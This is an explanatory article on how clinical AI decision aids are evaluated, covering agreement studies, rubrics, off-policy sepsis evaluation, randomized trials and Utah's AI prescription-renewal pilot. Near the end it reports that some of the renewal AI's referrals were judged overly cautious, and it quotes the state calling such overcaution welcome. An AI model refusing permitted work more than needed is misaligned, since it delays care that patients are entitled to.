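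The panel could also reject a choice that made sense for the patient. A 70-year-old with stage IV lung cancer had received only palliative radiation, and the panel thought the patient needed chemotherapy, which Watson had recommended. The treating doctor may have known something missing from the panel's spreadsheet, for example that the patient did not want it.

The researchers included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand. This helped Watson because the panel never had to reject a treatment that patients there could not get.

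### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

A more recent study avoided the problem of unreviewed matches but did not use blinding. It examined Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that uses AI from the company K Health. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat, and the software suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and can scroll down to read the suggestions.

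Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the AI software's suggestions with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits. The two agreed completely in 262 visits (57%). Experienced physicians graded both the suggestions and the decisions in all 199 visits where they differed and in a random sample of 85 where they agreed. The researchers weighted that sample to represent all 262 agreements, so their estimate covered the agreements as well as the disagreements.

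| Grade | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The graders graded the AI higher in 21% of visits and the physicians higher in 11%. In about 5% of visits, they graded both as inadequate or both as potentially harmful. If the AI and the physician had made the same choice in such a visit, it would have counted as a success in an agreement rate.

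The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the software's were in a structured format and the physicians' were partly free text. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. We can't tell how much this affected the result, but a small bias would have been enough to erase the AI's lead. The AI did better in about 96 of the 461 visits and worse in about 52, so the two would have tied if the graders had favored the physicians instead of the AI in about 22 visits.

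An "optimal" rating also required management that followed guidelines, which favored the software because K Health had built guideline rules into it. That advantage isn't necessarily unfair, since many of the graders' complaints about physicians concerned things like antibiotics for viral infections, where the guidelines are well supported. The physicians also had an advantage, because they could talk to the patient after the software had made its suggestions. Graders sometimes preferred the physician because the patient's story had changed during the video call.

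The result covers only visits in which the software was fairly confident. It withheld its recommendations in 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, and Zeltzer and colleagues left these out. They also had no follow-up data, so they don't know whether patients would have recovered faster on the AI's advice.

### Guessing the source, and liking the longer answer

Blinding removes bias about the source only if the raters can't guess it. The MYCIN raters saw drug names in a standard format, which gave them few clues, but the Bangkok oncologists may have recognized some American regimens. Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each recommendation and seeing whether they do better than chance.

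The source of advice is harder to hide when it comes from a language model, because models answer in paragraphs. For *WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, clinical experts wrote reference answers that averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A rater who sees a few such pairs will soon learn to tell the model's answers from the experts'.

Even a rater who never guesses the source may prefer the longer answer because it reads well and seems thorough. Blinding doesn't remove this preference, because it is a response to the text and would favor a fluent human equally. Sometimes the preference is justified, as when the longer answer includes a warning that the patient needs. But to test whether the aid picks good treatments, it is better to reduce both answers to the drug, dose, tests and referrals, as Yu and colleagues did with their prescriptions. Raters could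 then judge the explanations separately.

### Scoring rubrics written by physicians

Another approach is to have experts list what a good answer should contain, and then check each answer against the list. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might be that the answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks the answers, so physicians don't have to read every new one.

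A long answer has more chances to meet the criteria. HealthBench Professional, a newer version with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses that adjusted score and notes that length can influence automated grading. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that contains a medical claim to published evidence and weights the criteria by clinical importance and potential harm.

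In 2026, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, while answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI made both the test and the product. The test also covers documentation and medical research, so the 15-point gap does not mean that the model chooses better treatments by a similar margin.

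Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that graders disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test writers could reduce some disagreement by describing cases more fully, although these factors explained only about 3% of the variation.

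GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that this is weak evidence of its accuracy. They looked at 5,105 checks of whether an answer was factually correct, each made by GPT-4.1 and two physicians. All three agreed in 3,380 checks, or 66%. Suppose they were right whenever all three agreed. If GPT-4.1 was also right in the rest, it was 100% accurate and the physicians were 78.5% accurate. If it was wrong in the rest, it was 66% accurate and the physicians about 88%. The agreement data fit both extremes, though neither is likely.

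Experts may also apply a different standard when they grade than when they treat patients. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria about clinical facts or decisions come directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of actual care suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some departures from guidelines are poor care, and some are sensible adjustments to the patient. An aid that follows guidelines closely could therefore score well on such a rubric and still have a low agreement rate with the same physicians' treatment decisions.

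### Script concordance tests and errors the whole panel shares

Medical educators use script concordance tests for problems without a single right answer. Test-takers read about a patient and a possible decision, then learn a new fact and judge how it changes the case for that decision. A panel of experts answers the same questions first. The panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many panelists chose them.

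Suppose the decision is whether to give Anna Berg cisplatin, and the new fact is a blood test showing mild kidney damage. Of ten oncologists, six say cisplatin is now much less suitable, three say somewhat less suitable, and one says the result makes no difference. The first answer scores 1 point, the second 3/6 = 0.5, and the third 1/6, or about 0.17. If only the majority answer counted, the second answer would score 0, even though three of the ten oncologists chose it.

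The scoring still rewards agreement with the most popular answer. The ten oncologists would average about 0.77 on their own question, while an aid that always gave the most popular answer would score 1. Over a long test, such an aid would outscore nearly every specialist on the panel, even though it added nothing to what the panel as a whole already knew. An aid would lose points for giving the right answer when the panel was wrong.

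Blinded panels and rubrics, like simple matching, can favor advice that experts wrongly believe is good. A panel of cardiologists in 1988 could have preferred the drugs that CAST later found to be deadly, even without knowing who or what had recommended them. Adding more cardiologists who trusted those drugs would only have made the result look more certain. Unlike simple matching, a panel can recognize advice that is better than a particular clinician's, but only if the panelists know enough to see why it is better.

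Most current tests of treatment advice depend on such judgments. Of 789 language model evaluations that nominally involved treatment, Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 (89%) used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. In a larger set of 4,609 clinical evaluations, they found only 16 reusable tests of treatment advice that used real patients' outcomes.

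## Comparing what happened to patients

Some researchers have tried to include patients' outcomes in their evaluations. The easiest way is to return to the cases in an agreement study and check whether patients lived longer when their treatment matched the aid's advice. Other studies test whether the advice changes doctors' decisions. A few give the aid to some clinicians but not others and follow the patients of both groups. Of these methods, only the last tests fairly directly whether the aid helps.

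### Survival in Qingdao

Tian and colleagues compared survival among their 235 stomach cancer patients. The 128 whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, and the 107 whose treatment did not match lived for an average of 16.4 months. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.374 (95% confidence interval 0.220 to 0.634), meaning that at any given time, matched patients were dying at a little over a third of the rate of the others. The abstract gives 0.312 as the adjusted ratio, but the paper's results show that this is the unadjusted ratio.

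Tian and colleagues concluded from this result that Watson "can help patients achieve a good prognosis". But all of these patients had received the board's treatment, so Watson did not affect how long any of them lived.

The discordant group was sicker to begin with. Lymph node spread was in the most advanced category for 52.3% of them, compared with 37.5% of the matched patients. Watson matched the board in 77% of stage I cases but only 48% of stage IV cases. The adjustment covered stage, how abnormal the tumor's cells looked, and its HER2 status (HER2 is a protein that some drugs target). It did not separately cover lymph node spread or the tumor's growth pattern, which also differed between the groups. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in a study this small, a gap of 15 percentage points can still affect the comparison.

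The drugs are also an unlikely explanation. About half of the discordant patients received SOX, a regimen missing from Watson's options. If SOX works as well as earlier research suggests, it cannot explain why these patients would have died sooner. If IBM had added SOX to the options, these patients would have moved to the matched group, and the average survival of both groups would have changed even though each patient lived just as long.

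In stage IV, survival did not differ significantly between the groups. Some of the discordant patients had surgery after drugs had shrunk their tumors, and patients who respond that well tend to live longer anyway. This may have hidden a difference, just as sicker patients may have created one elsewhere. For stage II, the paper reports a significant difference in its results but no difference in its discussion. The discrepancy matters little because that stage had only 23 patients.

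### An aid that knows nothing about patients

This kind of comparison can easily favor a useless aid. Suppose 200 patients have the same cancer, and half are fit and half are frail. After three years, 80% of the fit patients and 30% of the frail ones are alive, whichever treatment they had. The board gives standard chemotherapy to most of the fit patients and a milder treatment to most of the frail ones. The aid recommends standard chemotherapy for every patient.

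| | Fit | Frail | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (standard chemotherapy) | 90 | 30 | 72 + 9 = 81 of 120 (67.5%) |
| Discordant (milder treatment) | 10 | 70 | 8 + 21 = 29 of 80 (36%) |

Patients whose treatment matched the aid's advice are nearly twice as likely to be alive, although its advice is uninformative and the treatments work equally well. The difference arises because the board gives standard treatment to patients who were likely to live anyway.

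The comparison can even make a harmful aid look good. Suppose standard chemotherapy lowers the survival of frail patients from 30% to 20%. The matched group then has 72 + 6 = 78 survivors out of 120, or 65%, still far above the 36% in the unmatched group. But if the board had followed the aid for every patient, 100 of the 200 would have survived, compared with 107 under the board's own choices.

If researchers knew which patients were frail, they could compare frail patients with each other and would see the harm. But doctors notice things that never reach the records, such as how easily a patient climbs onto the examination table. In Qingdao, adjusting for the recorded factors moved the hazard ratio from 0.312 to 0.374, where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Better measures of fitness might have moved it closer to 1, but we can't tell how far.

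### The AI Clinician for sepsis

A much larger study had the same problem. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed software for treating sepsis, in which an infection causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they often disagree about how much of each to give.

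The AI Clinician recommends one of 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Its developers used records from 17,083 intensive care admissions to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. They used most of these records to estimate how patients moved between states after each combination, then calculated which doses should give the best chance of surviving for 90 days.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the system on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The doctors' doses had been close to the recommended ones 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% for fluids. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, and it rose as doses moved further above or below them.

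Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already shown why this pattern is weak evidence. Their group included three of the AI Clinician's developers. They drew the same kind of graph for a similar sepsis program, a rule that picked doses at random and a rule that never treated anyone. In all three graphs, mortality was lowest where the recommended dose matched the dose given. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three graphs apart.

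The problem in the fit and frail example also occurs with real patients, because the sickest get the largest doses and are also the most likely to die. A rule that never treats anyone therefore matches the doctors on patients who were well enough to go without drugs. The random rule looked similar to the never-treat rule because most of the dose levels it could pick were tiny compared with what the sickest patients received.

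The AI Clinician's developers also used a more sophisticated method called importance sampling. It estimates how patients would have done under the software's policy by giving more weight to those whose actual treatment the software would have been likely to choose. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in their stay:

w = [P_aid(dose 1) / P_doctors(dose 1)] × [P_aid(dose 2) / P_doctors(dose 2)] × …

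Here P_aid is the probability that the aid would choose the dose the patient received, and P_doctors is the probability that doctors would give that dose to a patient in that state. If the aid always recommends a single dose, one mismatch makes the weight zero. Even if doctors gave the recommended dose 90% of the time and matches were independent, only about 25% of patients (0.9^13) would receive the recommended dose 13 times in a row.

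In Gottesman's data, the average stay covered 13 decisions. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned program, and their stays averaged 3.7 decisions, so the estimate depended on a few patients with unusually short stays. One version of the method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, because it counted only patients who had needed no treatment.

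In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to a similar result in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored better than the real doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the method ignores hard cases. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly at all against software that would have treated the patient differently.

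The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained their system's score. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. They also pointed out that Jeter's group had tested its own model on a much smaller set of patients.

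These are fair points, but they don't show that the high score was correct. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred where the doctors and the software differ, and those are the cases where the software could do better or worse than the doctors. They say the software is nowhere near ready to direct patients' treatment, and they called for clinical trials in their original paper. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) goes further and leaves out such scores, on the grounds that an obviously bad policy can get a very high one.

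A good average score can also mask worse results for some patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to score another sepsis program on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the program scored about 3 points higher than the doctors. Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, it scored about 3 points lower than the doctors, although that gap could have been due to chance. The drop from the simpler cases to these complex ones was statistically significant. Earlier interviews suggested that doctors most want help with complex cases.

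### Whether advice changes decisions

An aid that only advises can't improve outcomes unless it changes what doctors do. Two studies measured how often Watson did this. In *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support System on Treatment Decisions* (2020), Xu, Sepúlveda and colleagues asked ten oncologists to choose treatments for 1,977 patients in China before and after seeing Watson's options. The oncologists changed 105 decisions, or about 5%. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2019 that the tumor board at Manipal had changed its decision in 13.6% of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's advice.

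These figures put a tighter limit on Watson's possible effect than an agreement rate does, because doctors reject some of the advice they disagree with. If 5% of decisions change, the share of patients who survive for five years can rise or fall by at most five percentage points. The real effect would probably be much smaller, since many changes would be between treatments that work about equally well. Neither study shows whether the new choices were better for patients. The doctors also considered each case twice, so they may have made some of the changes largely because they took a second look, not because of Watson's advice. A control group that reconsidered its cases without seeing any advice could have shown how often that happens.

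Sivaraman and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with their sepsis program. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each and showed them the program's advice on all but one case. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case, so the study measured the quality of decisions by expert opinion, not by outcomes.

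| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without advice, so the experiment does not show that the program helped. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighboring dose, and these were optimal much more often than doses further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case.

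The argument's conclusion is about what happens when doctors follow the aid, but doctors in a hospital that buys one follow some of its advice, adapt some and ignore the rest. Their results could be better or worse than either the doctors or the aid would achieve alone. Counting how often doctors accept the advice doesn't show which. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, note that even a wrong diagnosis from an aid might prompt a doctor to order a useful test. An evaluator who only checked whether the doctor had accepted the right answer would count that case as a failure.

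### Penda Health: fewer errors, similar recoveries

A randomized trial uses chance to decide which clinicians get the aid, so both groups' patients should be about equally sick, apart from luck. Comparing the groups' average results gives an estimate of the aid's average effect. The effect on a single patient can't be observed, because each patient's clinician either has the aid or doesn't. The comparison includes every patient in each group, even those whose clinicians ignored the advice.

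Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has taken part in two such studies. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal but can leave the decision unchanged.

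Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Penda also phoned patients eight days later to ask whether they felt better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a second, independently led trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported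 event, so the outcome still included some expert judgment.

| | Clinicians' decisions, as rated by physicians | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan with the tool | Treatment failure: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

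Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. In the second trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers favored the tool (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results may differ in direction because some clinics supplied many more patients to one group than to the other. One supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another supplied 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

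Part of the improvement in ratings may have come from better notes. Korom's raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. The tool also prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, so a visit could have received a better rating even if the patient got the same care. But the raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which is harder to explain by better notes. They agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyze it.

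The patients' reports also had problems. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Korom and colleagues also found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when physicians judged that they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones). Some patients probably wanted a drug they didn't need and were satisfied once they had it. Counting visits to other clinics as failures would therefore have made inappropriate prescribing look better than appropriate prescribing.

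A tool can also help individual patients without visibly changing average outcomes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with prompting a referral she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, the baby might well have seemed no worse two weeks later, so a 14-day follow-up might not have recorded the missed referral as a failure.

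### Why better decisions may not show up in outcomes

In trials, decision aids have improved clinicians' performance more often than patients' outcomes. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 100 studies. The aids improved clinicians' performance in 62 of the 97 studies that measured it, but improved patients' outcomes in only 7 of the 52 that measured them. These were older systems, and many of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), early warning systems for sepsis have tended to affect neither treatment decisions nor outcomes.

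Simple arithmetic explains much of this. In the first Penda study, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. If the failure rate without the tool is 2%, a trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu's trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was probably too optimistic.

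A null result for outcomes is therefore compatible with either a small but worthwhile benefit or no benefit, and fewer rated errors can't show which is true. The rarest harms are even harder to study. In the second trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to the hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in such events could take over 100,000 patients.

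### Following women after a mammogram

In breast cancer screening, a much larger trial measured something closer to patients' health. It followed about 106,000 women in Sweden (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). Each woman was randomly assigned to have her mammogram read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it.

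Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Researchers could calculate these percentages only after follow-up, which revealed cancers that the radiologists had missed. In an agreement study, each extra cancer that the AI helped to find would have counted as a disagreement with the standard reading.

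Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some tumors would never have caused trouble. The trial therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which should be less common if screening catches dangerous tumors earlier. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is still useful because AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the interim results, and a hospital may accept equally good results for less work.

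The trial has not shown that fewer women die, and it tested diagnosis rather than treatment advice. Treatment advice is harder to check, so comparing what happened to patients is even more important.

### Testing software that keeps changing

Developers can reasonably object that a trial is too slow for software that changes every month, because hospitals may be using a different model by the time researchers publish the result. Agweyu and colleagues accept this and call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

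The part of a trial that involves patients can be fairly quick, though. PATH (2025), the health organization that sponsored the second Penda trial, announced it in March 2025. Enrollment took 12 weeks, from April to July, and each patient's outcome was due after 14 days. The journal accepted the paper in June 2026, so most of the delay came after the researchers had collected the main results. An early report could have shortened that delay, though it would save much less time in studies of cancer survival.

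An older trial can also remain informative after the model changes, because a tool's effect depends partly on how people use it. In the first month of Korom's study, clinicians with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could have been chance. The reduction rose to 13% after Penda made the tool faster and started coaching clinicians to respond to alerts, though the model was GPT-4o throughout. A hospital that installs a better model without this work might see less benefit than Penda did.

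Evaluators can test a new version more cheaply in "shadow mode", in which the software analyzes real visits but hides its advice. Penda ran AI Consult this way for the clinicians without access. In three of five safety reports from their visits, hidden red alerts might have prevented the problem if clinicians had seen and followed them. Shadow mode can quickly show where a new version's advice differs from the old one's, but not how clinicians would respond to it.

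Agreement is more useful when the reference is a version of the aid that a trial has already tested. Suppose a trial showed that version 1 prevents 10 treatment failures per 1,000 visits, and version 2 gives the same advice in 99.5% of visits. If clinicians respond to identical advice in the same way, version 2 can lose at most 5 of those 10, because its advice differs in only 5 visits per 1,000. At 98% agreement, the advice differs in 20 visits per 1,000, which could cancel the whole benefit, so the evaluator would need to examine those visits or run another trial.

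Another option is to randomize only the cases where the doctor and the aid disagree. Doctors would record their choice before seeing the aid's advice. If the aid recommended something else and both treatments were acceptable, researchers would randomly assign the patient to one of them. Anna Berg would be randomly assigned to carboplatin or cisplatin, if she agreed and her doctors thought both were safe for her kidneys.

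Randomizing only the patients on whom the aid and the board disagree requires far fewer patients than randomizing everyone. If the aid agrees with the board in 90% of cases, those patients would get the same treatment in either group of an ordinary trial, even if the doctors always followed the aid. The average difference in outcomes between the groups would therefore be a tenth of the difference among the disagreements. Because the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, a trial of everyone would need about 100,000 patients if 1,000 were enough for a trial of the disagreements alone. The hospital would have to screen around 10,000 patients to find those 1,000, which is still a tenth of the number needed for a trial of everyone.

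Such a trial would test step 4 directly, because it would measure how much harm or benefit results when the aid and the experts differ. It would leave out disagreements where the doctors thought the aid's choice was dangerous, since they could not ethically assign patients to that choice at random. It also wouldn't show whether doctors make better decisions with the aid in everyday use, so a hospital would still need a trial like Penda's to find that out.

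## Agreement as a condition for letting an AI renew prescriptions

Doctors could ignore advice from Watson or AI Consult, but Utah is testing an AI chatbot that may eventually act without a doctor's approval. The chatbot, from the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check every renewal at first, and the state uses how often they agree with the AI to help decide when they can check fewer.

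### The urgent care study

Doctronic's application to Utah cited a study of urgent care visits rather than prescription renewals. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 consecutive visits. The AI questioned each patient by text chat and wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The treatment plans matched in 496 visits (99.2%) and the main diagnoses in 405 (81%). Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reported that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

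OpenAI's GPT-4 decided which plans matched, and its instructions were very permissive. Two plans counted as a match if their core approach was similar, if they used recognized alternatives, or if one contained the other's key elements plus extra ones. The AI's notes often listed tests and drugs for several possible diagnoses, so a clinician's one-line plan had a good chance of matching something in them.

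One patient had a sore throat, and her daughter had just had strep. The AI thought a virus was the most likely cause and recommended a strep test, with an antibiotic only if the test was positive. The clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. GPT-4 counted the two plans as a match. It could also be too strict. Both plans for a man who had trouble swallowing included an endoscopy and omeprazole, yet GPT-4 counted them as one of only four mismatches in the study.

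The clinicians had also received the AI's note before each visit. In the strep case, the clinician wrote little more in their plan than that they had gone over the AI's plan with the patient. Some of the agreement may therefore come from clinicians adopting the AI's advice, as the doctors in Mongolia did with Watson's.

A physician later reviewed 97 visits in which the main diagnoses had not matched. The physician could easily tell which notes came from the AI, and preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in nine. In another 36, the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 the physician couldn't decide. Nobody reviewed the matching diagnoses in this way. Hayat and colleagues, who all own equity in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They still conclude that the AI can safely assess urgent care patients and plan their treatment on its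 own.

Even a better study of urgent care would have left doubt about step 2 of the argument, that the tested cases resemble those in actual use. The most common conditions in the study were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and the median patient was 39. Renewing a prescription means deciding whether a drug the patient may have taken for years is still suitable, which can depend on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or other illnesses. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

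### From full review to sampling

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets an AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. It checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses, and refers complicated cases to a physician.

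| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI's approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Also how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Also patient satisfaction and speed |

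The agreement sets no minimum agreement rate for moving to the next phase. The state has said Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but without a number, it is hard to know what result would keep the AI in Phase 1. Doctronic must, however, report agreement on approvals and denials separately, which is more informative than a single rate. None of the named benchmarks is a health outcome, although Doctronic must report any harm it learns about and review clinical outcomes once a year.

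The first 250 patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of them received a harmful renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. If there were still no harmful renewals after all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. The list has about 190 drugs, so many would probably have been renewed once or not at all by the end of Phase 1.

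News reports describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. That would be a much stronger test than reviewing 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

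Sampling in Phase 3 could easily miss rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Physicians would also see the sampled renewals only after the pharmacy had received them.

### The first five months

Utah published the first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these agreed with 91% of them. The AI referred the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and the rest overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

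If physicians judged every refusal in this way, 100 typical requests would divide as follows:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI refuses and refers | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI and the first physician agree on 84.8% of requests (65.5 + 19.3). Software that renewed everything would agree with the physicians 74% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.848 − 0.606)/(1 − 0.606), or about 0.6. The AI clearly distinguishes between requests to some extent, but it would have renewed about a quarter of those the first physician wanted to hold back (6.5 of 25.8).

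Physicians held back 9% of the AI's recommended renewals because they wanted more information, such as a lab result. They did not necessarily think these renewals were dangerous. A second physician looked at these cases and usually thought the renewal was fine, so at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the AI's recommended renewals.

As at Manipal, this selective second review could only raise the rate. If a renewal had needed both physicians' approval, the rate could have been at most 91%.

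*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison is useful if two physicians independently judged a representative set of requests. The two physicians disagreed in about two-thirds of the cases that got a second look, but those cases can't provide the comparison because they were selected after one physician had already found a problem.

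The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged renewals using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI did not ask about it, both the AI and the physician could wrongly approve the renewal. The state has started an independent review. It would be most informative if outside physicians took a random sample of requests, including ones that both the AI and Doctronic's physicians had approved, and decided each one from the patient's full medical record before seeing the AI's decision.

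### Wrong renewals and wrong refusals

An agreement rate counts a wrong renewal and an unnecessary refusal equally, but their consequences can be very different. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. An unnecessary refusal usually makes the patient wait for a physician, but a long wait can also be serious, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

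Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Suppose this eliminated all 8.7 unnecessary refusals per 100 requests, but the AI also began to approve two requests per 100 that it had rightly refused. Agreement would rise from about 85% to 91.5%, but the AI would also approve 8.5 renewals per 100 requests that the physician would have held back, up from 6.5. If the state looked only at overall agreement, the riskier version would seem better.

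The state seems to understand this. In its data sheet, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the office isn't rushing to reduce it.

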